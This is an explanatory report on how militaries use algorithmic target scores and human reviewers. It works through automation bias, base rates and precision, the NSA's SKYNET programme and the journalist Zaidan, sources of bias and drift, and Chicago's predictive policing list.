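# Human reliance on algorithmic target scores: automation bias and the role of the person who approves

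## What is a target score, and where does a person come in?

A target score is a number or rank expressing how closely a person or object matches what a software system has learned to treat as a target. Armed forces collect more phone records, drone footage and satellite images than their analysts can review, and some use scoring software to pick out possible targets. Such software is a kind of decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends or ranks options but leaves the formal decision to a person. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, uses "target" broadly to cover areas, structures, objects, individuals and groups of people. The United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower.

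Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort decision support systems by what they do with data. Some describe it (a map of where known vehicles stand), some predict from it (which of these men probably belongs to an armed group), and some prescribe a course of action (strike this site with that weapon). Many do more than one. A target score is a prediction. Software that ranks the scored names and proposes the top one for attack is also prescribing, even though the scores are the same. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, extends the term to software that can "ingest, generate, share, and act upon information". Taken literally, that definition would include systems that leave a person very little to decide, so the narrower meaning is more useful here.

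### One recommendation, from data to strike

In an invented case, an army is fighting an armed group in a city where one resident repairs mobile phones for a living. He swaps SIM cards all day, carries other people's handsets home and takes calls from hundreds of customers, a few of whom belong to the armed group.

The chain starts with data collection. The army's intelligence staff decide what data to gather and which known members of the group the software will learn from as examples. They see the repairman only as a row in a large dataset. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, count such choices as targeting decisions because they can fix a general type of target long before anyone uses the system in the field.

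Scoring comes next, and no person acts at this step. The software compares each resident's "pattern of life" (where he goes, when, and whom he calls) with the patterns of people already under suspicion, and gives him a score. The repairman gets 83 out of 100, which measures how closely his pattern resembles theirs. It would mean an 83 per cent chance of membership only if somebody had checked past scores and found that about 83 per cent of people who scored 83 were members, which is often hard to establish in a war.

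Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software puts a person or object forward as a target. The software puts the repairman forward if the threshold is 80, but if it is 85, no analyst ever opens his records. The officer who sets the threshold can see how many names each setting would produce, and perhaps some test results, but not which names are mistakes. The repairman is a false positive, a person or object wrongly marked as a target. The precision of the list is the share of those marked who really are targets, and it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real targets in the whole population that the software scored.

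An entity whose score crosses the threshold is nominated, and in orthodox practice most of the human work begins then. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* describes a sequence of nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritization, in which staff open a folder on each nominated entity and develop it further before the entity can become a candidate. Newer software can do much of that development. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, imagine analysts who ask for targets, receive a ranked list and pick from it. In their scenario, the list already combines information from intercepted calls, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and each entry shows a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of civilian harm.

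The reviewer checks a recommended target before anyone approves it. On the repairman's page she might find the score, some suspicious contacts, a photograph and an address. If she has time and access, she can open the raw call records or ask a colleague who knows the district. She may not learn that the man repairs phones if nobody collected that fact or the software doesn't show it on the page.

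The legal and civilian-harm checks come next. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property, and a military lawyer advises on whether the attack would meet the army's legal duties. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018), requires an estimate for every weapon that planners consider for a target. It also rules out deciding a strike that endangers civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". The lawyer sees the estimate, the proposed weapon and the identification as it reached her. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the software produces the estimate too. When the target prepares to move, the software offers a new plan using a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and the lawyer weigh the chance of escape against the added danger to civilians, but they don't reconsider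 whether the target is really a target.

The approver is the person with authority to order the attack, and may also be the reviewer. Under the US manual, the commander approves, rejects or modifies a draft list of targets, normally based on a briefing. By then, staff have condensed long target folders into short summaries. Commanders therefore relied on information that other people had selected well before software was involved, though a commander can ask the officer who wrote a summary why he left something out.

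The strike is the last step. The crew or unit has to establish "positive identification" by observing and analysing the target's characteristics, and check that the target is still where the plan puts it. Through a camera they can confirm that this is the man on the list, but not that he belongs on it. The process is not always this orderly. The US manual allows a much abbreviated approval when a single aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, and Blanchard and Bruun note that the phases of targeting can loop back or run at the same time.

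### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system differs from a decision-support system, at least in principle, because it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. It need not contain any AI; some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two by how they lead to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. Autonomous weapons also only carry out attacks, whereas decision-support systems also help draw up target lists beforehand and assess damage afterward.

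The same system can serve as decision support or as an autonomous weapon, depending on its mode and how operators use it. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages the target on its own. Blanchard and Bruun argue that when operators passively approve whatever appears on the screen, the army is in effect using its decision-support system as an autonomous weapon.

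Military writers describe the person's place in relation to a decision "loop". *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) explains that a person in the loop has to authorise the release of force, while a person on the loop supervises a system that can detect targets and fire on them by itself, and may have only a limited time to veto. If the person does nothing, the attack goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it.

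The person who approves the repairman's name is in the loop, but Bode warns that this person may be "ornamental", because rules that put a human in the loop typically take no account of that human's skills and frailties, or of how working with a machine shapes behaviour. This is why there are demands for meaningful human control, which means that people should have enough information, time, authority and responsibility to determine a use of force, not just formally approve it.

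What the software scores also affects how much a reviewer can check. Lavender, a system that Israeli officers reportedly used in Gaza, rated people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in an armed group, while another Israeli system, the Gospel, reportedly suggested buildings. (The Israeli military calls both of them tools for cross-referencing intelligence.) A person's score is usually an inference about allegiance from behaviour, which no photograph can confirm. A reviewer can at least look at a building, but must still infer what happens inside and who is sleeping there. Rank is relative, so the building at the top of a list is only a better match than the others, and it would still be at the top if none of them were a military objective.

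### Reliance and opacity

A person with the power to refuse can still rely on the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when the reviewer approves the repairman as a target even though his folder contains a picture of his shop. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, an analyst watching drone footage misses a family entering a building because the software, which usually marks people, has not marked them.

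Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting algorithmic advice that is good enough to accept. For example, a reviewer who once saw the software mistake a tractor for a rocket launcher might ignore its accurate warnings about launchers from then on. Calibrated reliance means trusting the system as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. The reviewer would accept its vehicle detections in open desert, where it did well in tests, but check each one in a crowded town, where nobody has tested it.

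Trust in automated systems should be distinguished from automation bias, though Nadibaidze and colleagues treat them as one phenomenon. Trusting an accurate system is not a bias. A high approval rate also proves little by itself, since careful and careless reviewers will both approve nearly everything if nearly all the recommendations are right. A careful reviewer would reject more of the wrong recommendations, but during a war nobody has a reliable list of those.

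To judge how far to trust a system, a reviewer has to know when it is likely to fail. Opacity, the user's inability to find out why a system gave its output, makes this harder. Sometimes the cause is technical complexity, because the model combines thousands of weak signals in a way that even its engineers cannot restate as reasons. Sometimes it is secrecy, as when the decisive item was an informer's tip that the reviewer has no clearance to read, or the manufacturer does not disclose the design. And sometimes the user lacks the training to know what a figure such as "confidence 0.83" measures, even though the manual explains it. These causes need different remedies. A better explanation tool, for example, does not give a reviewer access to a classified source.

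When policy papers discuss opacity, they mostly mean technical complexity. Blanchard and Bruun describe the "black box" problem as including a shortage of methods for working out when and how a system might fail. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that opacity limits testing before use, so an armed force may field a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand. Rosen and Anderson-Samways do discuss training, and want operators, commanders and technical staff to learn how these systems fail.

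Opacity can also build up along the chain. Blanchard and Bruun point out that if analysts rely on automated outputs early on, it may become harder to reconstruct later how a decision to use force came about. In the repairman's case, the commander may fully understand the briefing but have no way to trace it back to a drawer full of SIM cards.

### Checking the machine against its own selection

Armed forces keep a person in the chain largely to catch the machine's errors, but that person often judges from material the machine selected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In the repairman's case, the reviewer sees his contacts with members of the armed group because those contacts raised his score. His several hundred ordinary customers did not raise it and may not appear, so what the reviewer sees can be badly misleading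 even if all of it is accurate.

Blanchard and Bruun stress that decision-support systems are meant to give a reduced picture of the battlefield by filtering out what looks like noise, so the risk may come from a design choice rather than a technical fault or human error. Later checks do not necessarily help. If the reviewer, the lawyer and the commander all work from the same output, their three approvals rest on a single body of evidence. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, studied the reported Israeli use of such systems and concluded that they are increasingly used to help identify, select and nominate targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

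In defence of filtering, nobody can read all the data, which is why the software exists, and analysts working by hand leave things out too. Blanchard and Bruun list less manual sifting and more room for harder thinking among the intended benefits. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Nadibaidze and colleagues, has said that faster and broader analysis may help people follow the law and reduce the danger to civilians. Human Rights Watch, however, argues that decision support can degrade the judgement it is meant to assist.

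The same software can lead to either outcome. Much depends on whether the reviewer can look beyond what the system selected, to the raw records or a source the system didn't use, and on whether she has the time and authority to say no. A faster cycle makes this harder because the attack can come before better information arrives. For the repairman, one call to somebody who knows his street might be enough, but the reviewer can't tell from his page that his case needs one.

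## How often is a high score wrong?

Even if a reviewer misses an individual mistake, such as the phone repairman, an army can estimate how many mistakes its whole list contains, but it needs figures other than the scores to do so.

### What a score of 90 means

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, here "member of the armed group" and "not a member". Its developers describe each person by traits that a computer can count, such as how many SIM cards he used last month, how many nights he spent away from home and how many of his contacts are already under suspicion. They also supply examples of people they believe are members and people they believe are not. The program then searches for a combination of traits that separates the two groups.

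In the simplest version, the model learns a weight for each trait. Swapping SIM cards every week might add 30 points and a call to a known member 25, while ten years at the same address might subtract 10. The score is the total, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Another method, the random forest, builds many "decision trees", each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the traits, from different random portions of the examples. Each tree votes on whether the person is a member, and the score is the percentage of trees that vote "member". All the trees learned from the same pool of examples, so they may share the same mistakes, and a score of 90 does not mean that 90% of the people with that score are really members.

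A score is calibrated if, at every point on the scale, it equals the percentage of people with that score who are members. For example, 60 per cent of the people who score 60 should be members. To check this, developers need a set of people whose status somebody has established without using the score. If only 40 per cent of those who scored about 90 were members, the developers can relabel 90 as 40. This doesn't change anyone's place in the ranking, so a classifier can rank people well even when its scores are useless as probabilities.

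One common cause of poor calibration is training data with a different mix of members and non-members from the population being scored. Suppose the developers train on equal numbers of each, and that within this mix a score of 90 means a 90 per cent chance of membership, or odds of nine to one. In a city where only 3 per cent of people are members, the odds before considering a person's traits are 3 to 97 instead of one to one. The odds for someone who scores 90 are then 9 × 3/97, or about 0.28 to one, a probability of about 22 per cent.

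Calibration also holds only on average. Even if 83 per cent of all people who score 83 are members, it is possible that hardly any of the phone repairmen with that score are.

### Working out the precision of a list

For a whole list, the figure that matters is its precision. Besides the base rate, it depends on the detection rate (the share of real targets that the software flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of everyone else that it flags):

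precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The top line is the share of the population that the software flags correctly, and the bottom line is the share that it flags at all.

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are not. One threshold flags 80 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the others, which gives 24,000 correct flags and 19,400 wrong ones. The precision, or share of flags that are correct, is 55 per cent. A stricter threshold flags half the fighters and 0.2 per cent of the others. The table adds a third, looser threshold.

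| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15,000 (50%) | 1,940 (0.2%) | 89% |
| Loose | 24,000 (80%) | 19,400 (2%) | 55% |
| Very loose | 27,000 (90%) | 58,200 (6%) | 32% |

At the loose setting, about 45 of every hundred names on the list are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is 2 per cent. That rate is the share of non-fighters who are wrongly listed, and there are 32 non-fighters for every fighter. An officer who hears the 2 per cent figure may think it means that two names in every hundred on the list are wrong.

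The base rate can change the result just as much. If the army uses the same software at the loose setting in a city of the same size with 3,000 fighters, it will flag 2,400 of them and 19,940 other people. Precision will fall to 11 per cent, even though the software's error rates are the same as before. A good test result in one city therefore doesn't show that the software will be as precise in another, or even in the same city after most of the fighters have left.

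### When commanders want more targets

Suppose the army has worked through the strict list and its commanders ask for more names. Moving to the loose threshold adds 26,460 people, of whom only 9,000, or 34 per cent, are fighters. The figure for the whole loose list is higher, at 55 per cent, because it includes the more accurate strict list. Moving to the very loose threshold adds another 41,800 people, of whom only 7 per cent are fighters. Accuracy falls because the fighters who most resemble the training examples are already on the list, and at lower scores there are far more ordinary people than fighters.

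If the number of reviewers stays the same, they can spend only about two-fifths as long on each name on the loose list as they could on the strict one, even though the share of wrong names has risen from 11 to 45 per cent. A reviewer who got used to the strict list may not notice the increase in errors, because the pages look much the same.

A low threshold is sometimes reasonable, because the strict setting misses 15,000 fighters, who may go on to kill people. If analysts use the list only to decide whom to look into next, a wrong name wastes some of an analyst's time and takes away some of the person's privacy, and a precision of 32 per cent could be quite useful. A low threshold becomes dangerous when an army sets it to find leads and then treats the names as targets.

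### "90 per cent accurate"

People often describe such software with a single accuracy figure. For instance, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) relays a claim from unnamed intelligence sources that Lavender was "only 90% accurate in identifying militants". That could mean that 90 per cent of the people it flagged were militants, so a list of 10,000 names would contain 1,000 mistakes.

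It could also mean that the software correctly classified 90 per cent of everyone it scored. In the invented city, it would then make 100,000 mistakes. If the software were right about 90 per cent of fighters and 90 per cent of other people, it would flag 27,000 fighters and 97,000 others, a precision of 22 per cent. So the same phrase can describe a list on which one name in ten is wrong or a list on which nearly eight in ten are.

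Measuring accuracy over the whole population makes software look better than it is, especially when real targets are rare. The loose threshold classifies 97.5 per cent of the city correctly, although almost half of its flags are wrong. Software that never flagged anybody would score 97 per cent. The measure also counts missing a fighter and wrongly flagging a shopkeeper as equal mistakes. In *War and Technology*, French argues that comparing error rates in this way may be "fundamentally misguided", because the kinds of errors a system makes matter ethically as well as the number. Her example is a medical system that makes fewer mistakes than human medics overall but consistently underestimates the chances of survival of one race or gender.

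### SKYNET

Armed forces rarely publish error rates for real systems, but The Intercept (2015) published one set in slides that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The slides describe SKYNET, a programme that searched phone records in Pakistan for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one such courier.

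The records contained metadata (who called whom, when and from where), not the content of calls. According to an NSA presentation reproduced in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), they came from major Pakistani telephone companies. The presentation also lists behaviour that analysts considered suspicious, including regular trips between Peshawar and Lahore, phones that only received calls, phones that often went off the network, and "excessive" swapping of SIM cards or handsets. The phone repairman would have shown at least the last of these behaviours.

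NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a presentation dated 5 June, describes the main experiment. The analysts had data on about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that the NSA had seen in Pakistan and that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They measured up to 80 features of how each phone moved and communicated. As examples of couriers, they had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities.

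Because they had so few examples, they trained the classifier on six pairs, tested whether it could find the seventh among other Pakistani phones, and repeated this until each pair had been left out once. For comparison they used 100,000 random phones, which they assumed did not belong to targets. Their first method averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. Its best version had to flag 20 per cent of the other phones to catch half the couriers. A random forest also caught half, but flagged only 0.18 per cent of the other phones.

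The analysts then looked for more training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracting the mobile numbers and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, again with half the couriers missed. But nothing on the slides indicates that anyone had confirmed that the added phones belonged to couriers, and the analysts had picked them partly for the kind of travel the classifier was meant to detect.

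Across 55 million selectors, 0.18 per cent is 99,000 and 0.008 per cent is 4,400. The slides don't estimate the number of couriers, so nobody can calculate the precision from them. If there were 1,000 courier phones, a guess for illustration, the better classifier would have flagged 500 of them along with about 4,400 others, a precision of 10 per cent. The earlier version's precision would have been about half of one per cent.

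The measured rates are uncertain because they rest on small counts. Half of seven pairs is three or four, and 0.008 per cent of 100,000 phones is eight. Another measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse when the analysts added the extra examples, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. It is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, so a higher figure is better. With so few couriers in the test, it's hard to know how much either change means.

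When the analysts ran the classifier on all 55 million selectors, they had no list of true couriers to check the results against. Instead they counted how many of the top scorers were already "tasked", which The Intercept takes to mean already under surveillance. There were 21 in the top 500, compared with 0.64 expected by chance, and six in the top 100, 46 times as many as expected by chance. The analysts wrote that this led them to believe "we're on the right track".

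That is decent evidence that the ranking wasn't random, but much weaker evidence that the classifier found couriers, since the NSA monitors people for many reasons. On the visible part of the list, The Intercept found people supposedly linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 selectors in the top 500 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to other people, such as lorry drivers.

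### The journalist with the high score

The analysts' example was Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. A phone that was "PROB" his, apparently meaning "probably", had the highest score among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The slide doesn't give his rank among all 55 million. It shows his photograph and a terrorism watch-list number, and labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera.

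Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. His work required him to travel and make contacts in the same circles as the couriers, since he received bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast and had interviewed him several times. "Our job as journalists is to reach out to everybody," he told The Intercept (*Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, 2015). The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism and pointed out that journalists in Pakistan routinely interview militants.

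If Zaidan's account of himself is true, the analysts presented a false positive as a success. The Intercept noted that the government seems to have suspected him before SKYNET scored him, since he already had a watch-list number. The score may have looked like independent confirmation of that suspicion. But the presentation gives no reason for his listing. If he was listed for meeting militants, his listing and his score both resulted from his job.

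### Did the scores lead to strikes?

Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reported that other leaked documents showed the United States identifying drone targets partly through metadata and phone tracking. The NSA declined to explain how it used SKYNET's results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes the argument that followed. Patrick Ball, a data scientist, criticized using machine learning to classify people as terrorists from their phone metadata. Martin Robbins, writing in the Guardian, questioned whether SKYNET had been a basis for targeting decisions.

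Just Security thought the programme probably didn't select targets alone, and that metadata analysis was more likely one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. The presentation in The Intercept's *SKYNET* fits this view, because it lists the courier model among many analytical tools and has a "human in the loop" evaluate and prioritise the travel reports. However, the slide concerns the choice of whom to investigate and doesn't show what happened to a name after that.

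In 2017 Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had narrowly escaped five air strikes in Syria, sued the US government, alleging that it had put them on a kill list. The district court dismissed Zaidan's claim the next year. It accepted for the sake of argument that SKYNET had listed him as a potential terrorist, but found only speculation to connect that list to a kill list, because he had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had targeted.

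Zaidan did not appeal, according to appeals judge Henderson's opinion in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel* (2021). Kareem's claim went further, but the district court dismissed it in 2019 after the government invoked the state secrets privilege. The appeals court instead ordered it dismissed because Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American and aimed at him. Neither court examined how the government used SKYNET's scores. The published slides neither connect the programme to any particular strike nor rule out a connection.

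### Why the true error rate is hard to learn

Measuring the precision of a list requires evidence, other than the score, of what the people on it really were. Investigators can gather this after an arrest by questioning the prisoner, searching his home and checking his story, but after an air strike the phone and the witnesses may be gone, and the army may have no access to the site. Just Security refers to records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown".

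Figures for precision can be almost meaningless when many of the dead are unidentified. Suppose strikes kill 1,000 people whom software had flagged, and investigators identify 200 of them, of whom 180 were fighters. The army could then report that 90 per cent of the identified dead were fighters. But the precision was 18 per cent if none of the other 800 were fighters, and 98 per cent if all of them were. The 200 are also unlikely to be typical, because an armed group may announce its members' deaths, and the army already has files on some of those members. An army that counts unidentified men as fighters would record 98 per cent despite knowing nothing about the other 800.

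The blog emptywheel argued in a comment on Zaidan's case that US intelligence agencies should account better for the unidentified men killed in drone strikes. Zaidan was well known and could answer the charge in public, but a trader with the same travel pattern might have died in a strike and been recorded as "unknown".

An army can get a better estimate by picking people at random from the list before any attack and having investigators check them without seeing the scores. The sample has to be random because the cases that are easiest to check may not be typical. Estimating how many fighters the software misses takes much more work. At the loose threshold in the invented city, the 956,600 people whom the software didn't flag include 6,000 fighters, so investigators who checked a random 1,000 of those people would expect to find about six fighters.

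## How do bias and chance correlations get into a score?

Mistakes on a target list affect some groups more than others. If software treats SIM-swapping as suspicious, it will repeatedly list phone repairmen, who swap SIM cards for work, and rarely list bakers. Engineers sometimes call any such skew a bias, whether or not it does harm. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives better in London because it was trained there. In debates about military AI, "bias" usually means that a system works worse for some groups of people, such as one sex or ethnicity, without good reason.

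Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, distinguish three kinds of bias. Preexisting bias comes from society and enters through the data. Technical bias comes from how developers build the system, for example when they use categories that are too coarse. Emergent bias arises in use, as officers interpret the results and feed their decisions back into the system. Bode and Bhila trace these biases through data selection, design, use and the review afterwards. Their examples are mostly hypothetical and they give no error rates for any military system, so they don't show how much bias there is.

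Whether a reviewer could find a mistake by spending longer on the page depends on where the mistake began.

### Who counts as a member?

Somebody has to decide which people in the training data to label as members of an armed group. A group that governs a town employs clerks and cooks as well as fighters, and some people on its old lists have left. Reports on the training of Lavender raise the same problem. If many of the "members" in the training data are clerks, the software learns to find clerks. Tests won't reveal this, because they use the same labels. Suppose 90 per cent of the people on a list are members by the army's label, but 30 per cent of those members are clerks and the rest are fighters. The army will report a precision of 90 per cent, while only 63 per cent of the people on the list are fighters.

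Labels can also contain prejudice. Bode and Bhila warn that developers could build a system on the assumption that any devout Muslim is "extreme".

A reviewer looking at a clerk's page might correctly see that he is on the group's payroll and has called its commanders. With more time, she may learn that he does the accounts. But if her instructions use the same broad definition of a member as the training data, she will approve him as a target however long she takes.

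### Who is in the data?

Suppose a city has two districts of equal size with the same share of fighters, but the army has watched the northern one more closely. Of the 100 fighters it knows about, 80 live in the north, while its examples of ordinary residents come equally from both districts. Software trained on these examples will rate a northerner's odds of being a fighter four times as high as those of an otherwise identical southerner. Blanchard and Bruun point out that this kind of error can arise even when the record of past targets is accurate, if the army looked for targets in some places more than others.

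More review time could make this error worse. The northerner's folder contains more intercepted calls and informers' tips because the army collected more of them, and the longer the reviewer reads, the more she will find that looks suspicious. To correct for this, she would need to know how closely the army had watched each district, and a page about one man is unlikely to include that information.

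Software may also fail to recognise people at all if their group rarely appears in the data. *Falling under the radar* (Bode, 2024) describes how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three facial-recognition programs. All three were far more accurate on men's faces than on women's, and they generally did better on lighter skin. The worst failed on a third of dark-skinned women.

In targeting, such a failure can leave civilians undetected. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of software that checks an area for civilians but misses people in wheelchairs because its training data contained few of them. The software then shows the reviewer an empty street, and extra time helps her only if she spends it on the raw footage. Developers can reduce the problem by collecting more data about the local population, but Bruun and Bo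 note that this can mean more surveillance of the people the data are meant to protect.

### Stand-in traits

Fighters who wear no uniform are hard to recognise, so developers use measurable traits as substitutes for membership of an armed group. Bruun and Bo mention prepaid phone cards and rifles. An army might associate prepaid cards with its enemy, but migrant workers use them too, and people in some places carry rifles for hunting or at celebrations. Contacts are another common substitute, but a doctor who treats wounded fighters will have many fighters' numbers in his phone. If a family shares one phone, a son's calls may raise his father's score.

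Sex and age can also serve as substitutes. Bode warns that software may wrongly assess people as combatants because of their age, gender or skin tone. Such traits are difficult to deal with because they often do predict membership. Suppose 200,000 of the million people in the invented city are men between 18 and 40, and 29,000 of the city's 30,000 fighters belong to that group. A man of that age is then almost five times as likely as the average resident to be a fighter. But about 85 per cent of these men are not fighters, and they will make up most of the false positives if software gives points for being a young man.

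Removing age and sex from the data may not solve this. Blanchard and Bruun write that software can reproduce stereotypes even after developers remove sensitive characteristics, because it picks up patterns the developers don't notice. A phone that is at a boys' secondary school every weekday probably belongs to a young male, even if the database has no column for sex.

Review time helps more with this kind of error than with most others. A reviewer with an afternoon and access to local knowledge could find the innocent explanations for the repairman's SIM cards and the doctor's contacts. Review time helps less when the trait that raised the score is being a young man, because there is no innocent explanation for the reviewer to find.

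### Correlations that exist only in the training data

Sometimes a trait predicts who is a fighter in the training data only because of how the army gathered the data, which is called a spurious correlation. Suppose an army trains its software on 100 fighters and 100 other people. It captured the fighters' phones in a border region, where 90 per cent of people, fighters or not, use a phone company called BorderTel. It took the other records from the capital, where 5 per cent of people use it. In the training data, 90 fighters and five non-fighters use BorderTel, so the software learns to multiply a person's odds of being a fighter by 18 if they are a BorderTel customer.

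The army then uses the software in the border region, where 3 per cent of people are fighters. Fighters and non-fighters there are equally likely to be BorderTel customers, so a customer's chance of being a fighter is still 3 per cent. Even if the developers have corrected for the low base rate, so that the software starts from odds of 3 to 97, it multiplies those odds by 18 and estimates the chance at about 36 per cent.

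If the developers hold back some of the 200 examples for a test, the software will pass, since the held-back examples contain the same coincidence. A reviewer would also have trouble noticing the coincidence. The page may correctly show that the man uses BorderTel, and more time with his records will only confirm it. To find the problem, she would have to ask how many of his innocent neighbours also use BorderTel.

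In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found this fault in image classifiers they had trained to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients came largely from different collections. The classifiers did very well on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. The researchers found that the results depended partly on text markers at the edges of the images and the position of the patients' shoulders, which have nothing to do with infected lungs. They could discover the fault because they had outside X-rays with known diagnoses. An army entering a new city may have no comparable set of people whose status it knows.

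A correlation can also arise by chance, especially when there are many traits and few examples. Suppose an army has seven known members and 80 yes-or-no traits, roughly the numbers in the NSA's SKYNET experiment. If half the population has each trait and the traits are unrelated to one another and to membership, the chance that all seven members share at least one trait is still 47 per cent. Software could easily mistake such a trait for a sign of membership.

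### When the world changes

A correlation that was real during training can disappear later, which engineers call drift. Before a war, sleeping at a different address every week might be rare among civilians and fairly common among fighters. After a month of bombing, half the city may be doing it, and fighters may have learned to leave their phones at home.

Moving the software to a new place can have the same effect. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a threat-detection tool that was trained on rural data and becomes inaccurate in a city. Bode adds that suitable military data are scarce and may come from a single conflict and type of operation. According to Bode and Bhila, the American targeting programme Project Maven initially labelled data for the campaign against Islamic State, so its developers had particular groups of people in mind.

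The reviewer's page looks the same after the change as before it. If she handles many cases, she may notice that everyone on her list has moved house, and she might check why if she had more time per case. But the army would have to investigate a fresh random sample to learn how much worse the list has become.

Out-of-date records cause errors even when the software has learned the right patterns. If a database still describes a building as a barracks two years after a clinic moved in, the software will score it as a barracks. An old record reportedly contributed to the strike at Minab during the war with Iran. Extra review time is more likely to expose this error than any other, provided that the page shows the date of each record and the reviewer can order new pictures.

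### When past targets become training data

Retraining the software can make the error about the northern district worse. Suppose the army investigates the 100 people with the highest scores, all of them northerners, and finds that 50 are fighters. It now knows of 130 northern fighters and still only 20 southern ones. When it retrains the software on these cases, a northern address will count for even more, although the two districts have the same share of fighters. The effect is stronger if the army attacks the 100 people instead and records all the dead as fighters, because the software then also learns from the people killed by mistake as if they were fighters.

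Bode and Bhila describe a similar loop in which a system repeatedly flags people of one gender and appearance from one neighbourhood, and comes to classify everyone who fits that description as a threat. They add that the purpose of such software may be to increase the number of targets by linking more and more people to existing ones. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that AI targeting turns patterns in historical data into seemingly inevitable threats, whether or not the threats are real. But any forecast, including an analyst's, relies on the past. The loop becomes dangerous when nobody checks the people the system did not select.

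A reviewer who looks up earlier cases will find a long record of northern fighters, and the more of it she reads, the more reasonable the score will seem. She may also pick up the system's bias. Bode and Bhila cite research suggesting that people can do this and keep making the same errors after they stop using the system.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Several of these errors occurred in a police system that outsiders have examined. From 2012, the Chicago Police Department used a series of models to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. In a 2013 pilot, a model based on networks of people arrested together produced a Strategic Subject List of 426 names. Headquarters sent the list to district commanders and left them to decide what to do about the people on it.

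Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions put into practice*. They used a statistical model of the city's past homicides to test whether the trend changed after the list was introduced, and found no effect. They also matched people on the list with unlisted people whose records made them about equally likely to be on it, and compared the two groups on five measures related to gun violence. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

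This suggests that being on the list did not protect people. It doesn't prove that the model picked the wrong people, because the researchers compared them with others at similar risk. The extra arrests are harder to interpret. The people on the list may have been more violent in ways that were not in the records, which matching could not account for. Saunders and colleagues suggest another possibility, that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

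If the list prompted the arrests, they would be poor evidence that it was accurate. mathbabe's *Chicago’s “Heat List” predicts arrests, doesn’t protect people or deter crime* (2016) had already criticized the police for arresting people on their lists and then citing the share of arrested people who were on the lists as a sign of accuracy. Later versions of the model also used arrests as inputs, so an arrest prompted by the list could raise a person's next score.

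By July 2018 the police had scored 399,412 people. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the score included everyone whom the police had arrested at least once in the previous four years. Its inputs included:

- the person's age at the latest arrest
- how often the person had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault
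- arrests for violence, weapons and drugs
- gang affiliation

A driver arrested over a minor traffic offence could have a score, while someone who had been shot but never arrested could not. This was a sampling error, because the system was also supposed to predict victims. The model also counted arrests as though the person had committed the crime, even if a court later acquitted him. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a score could be more than two years out of date.

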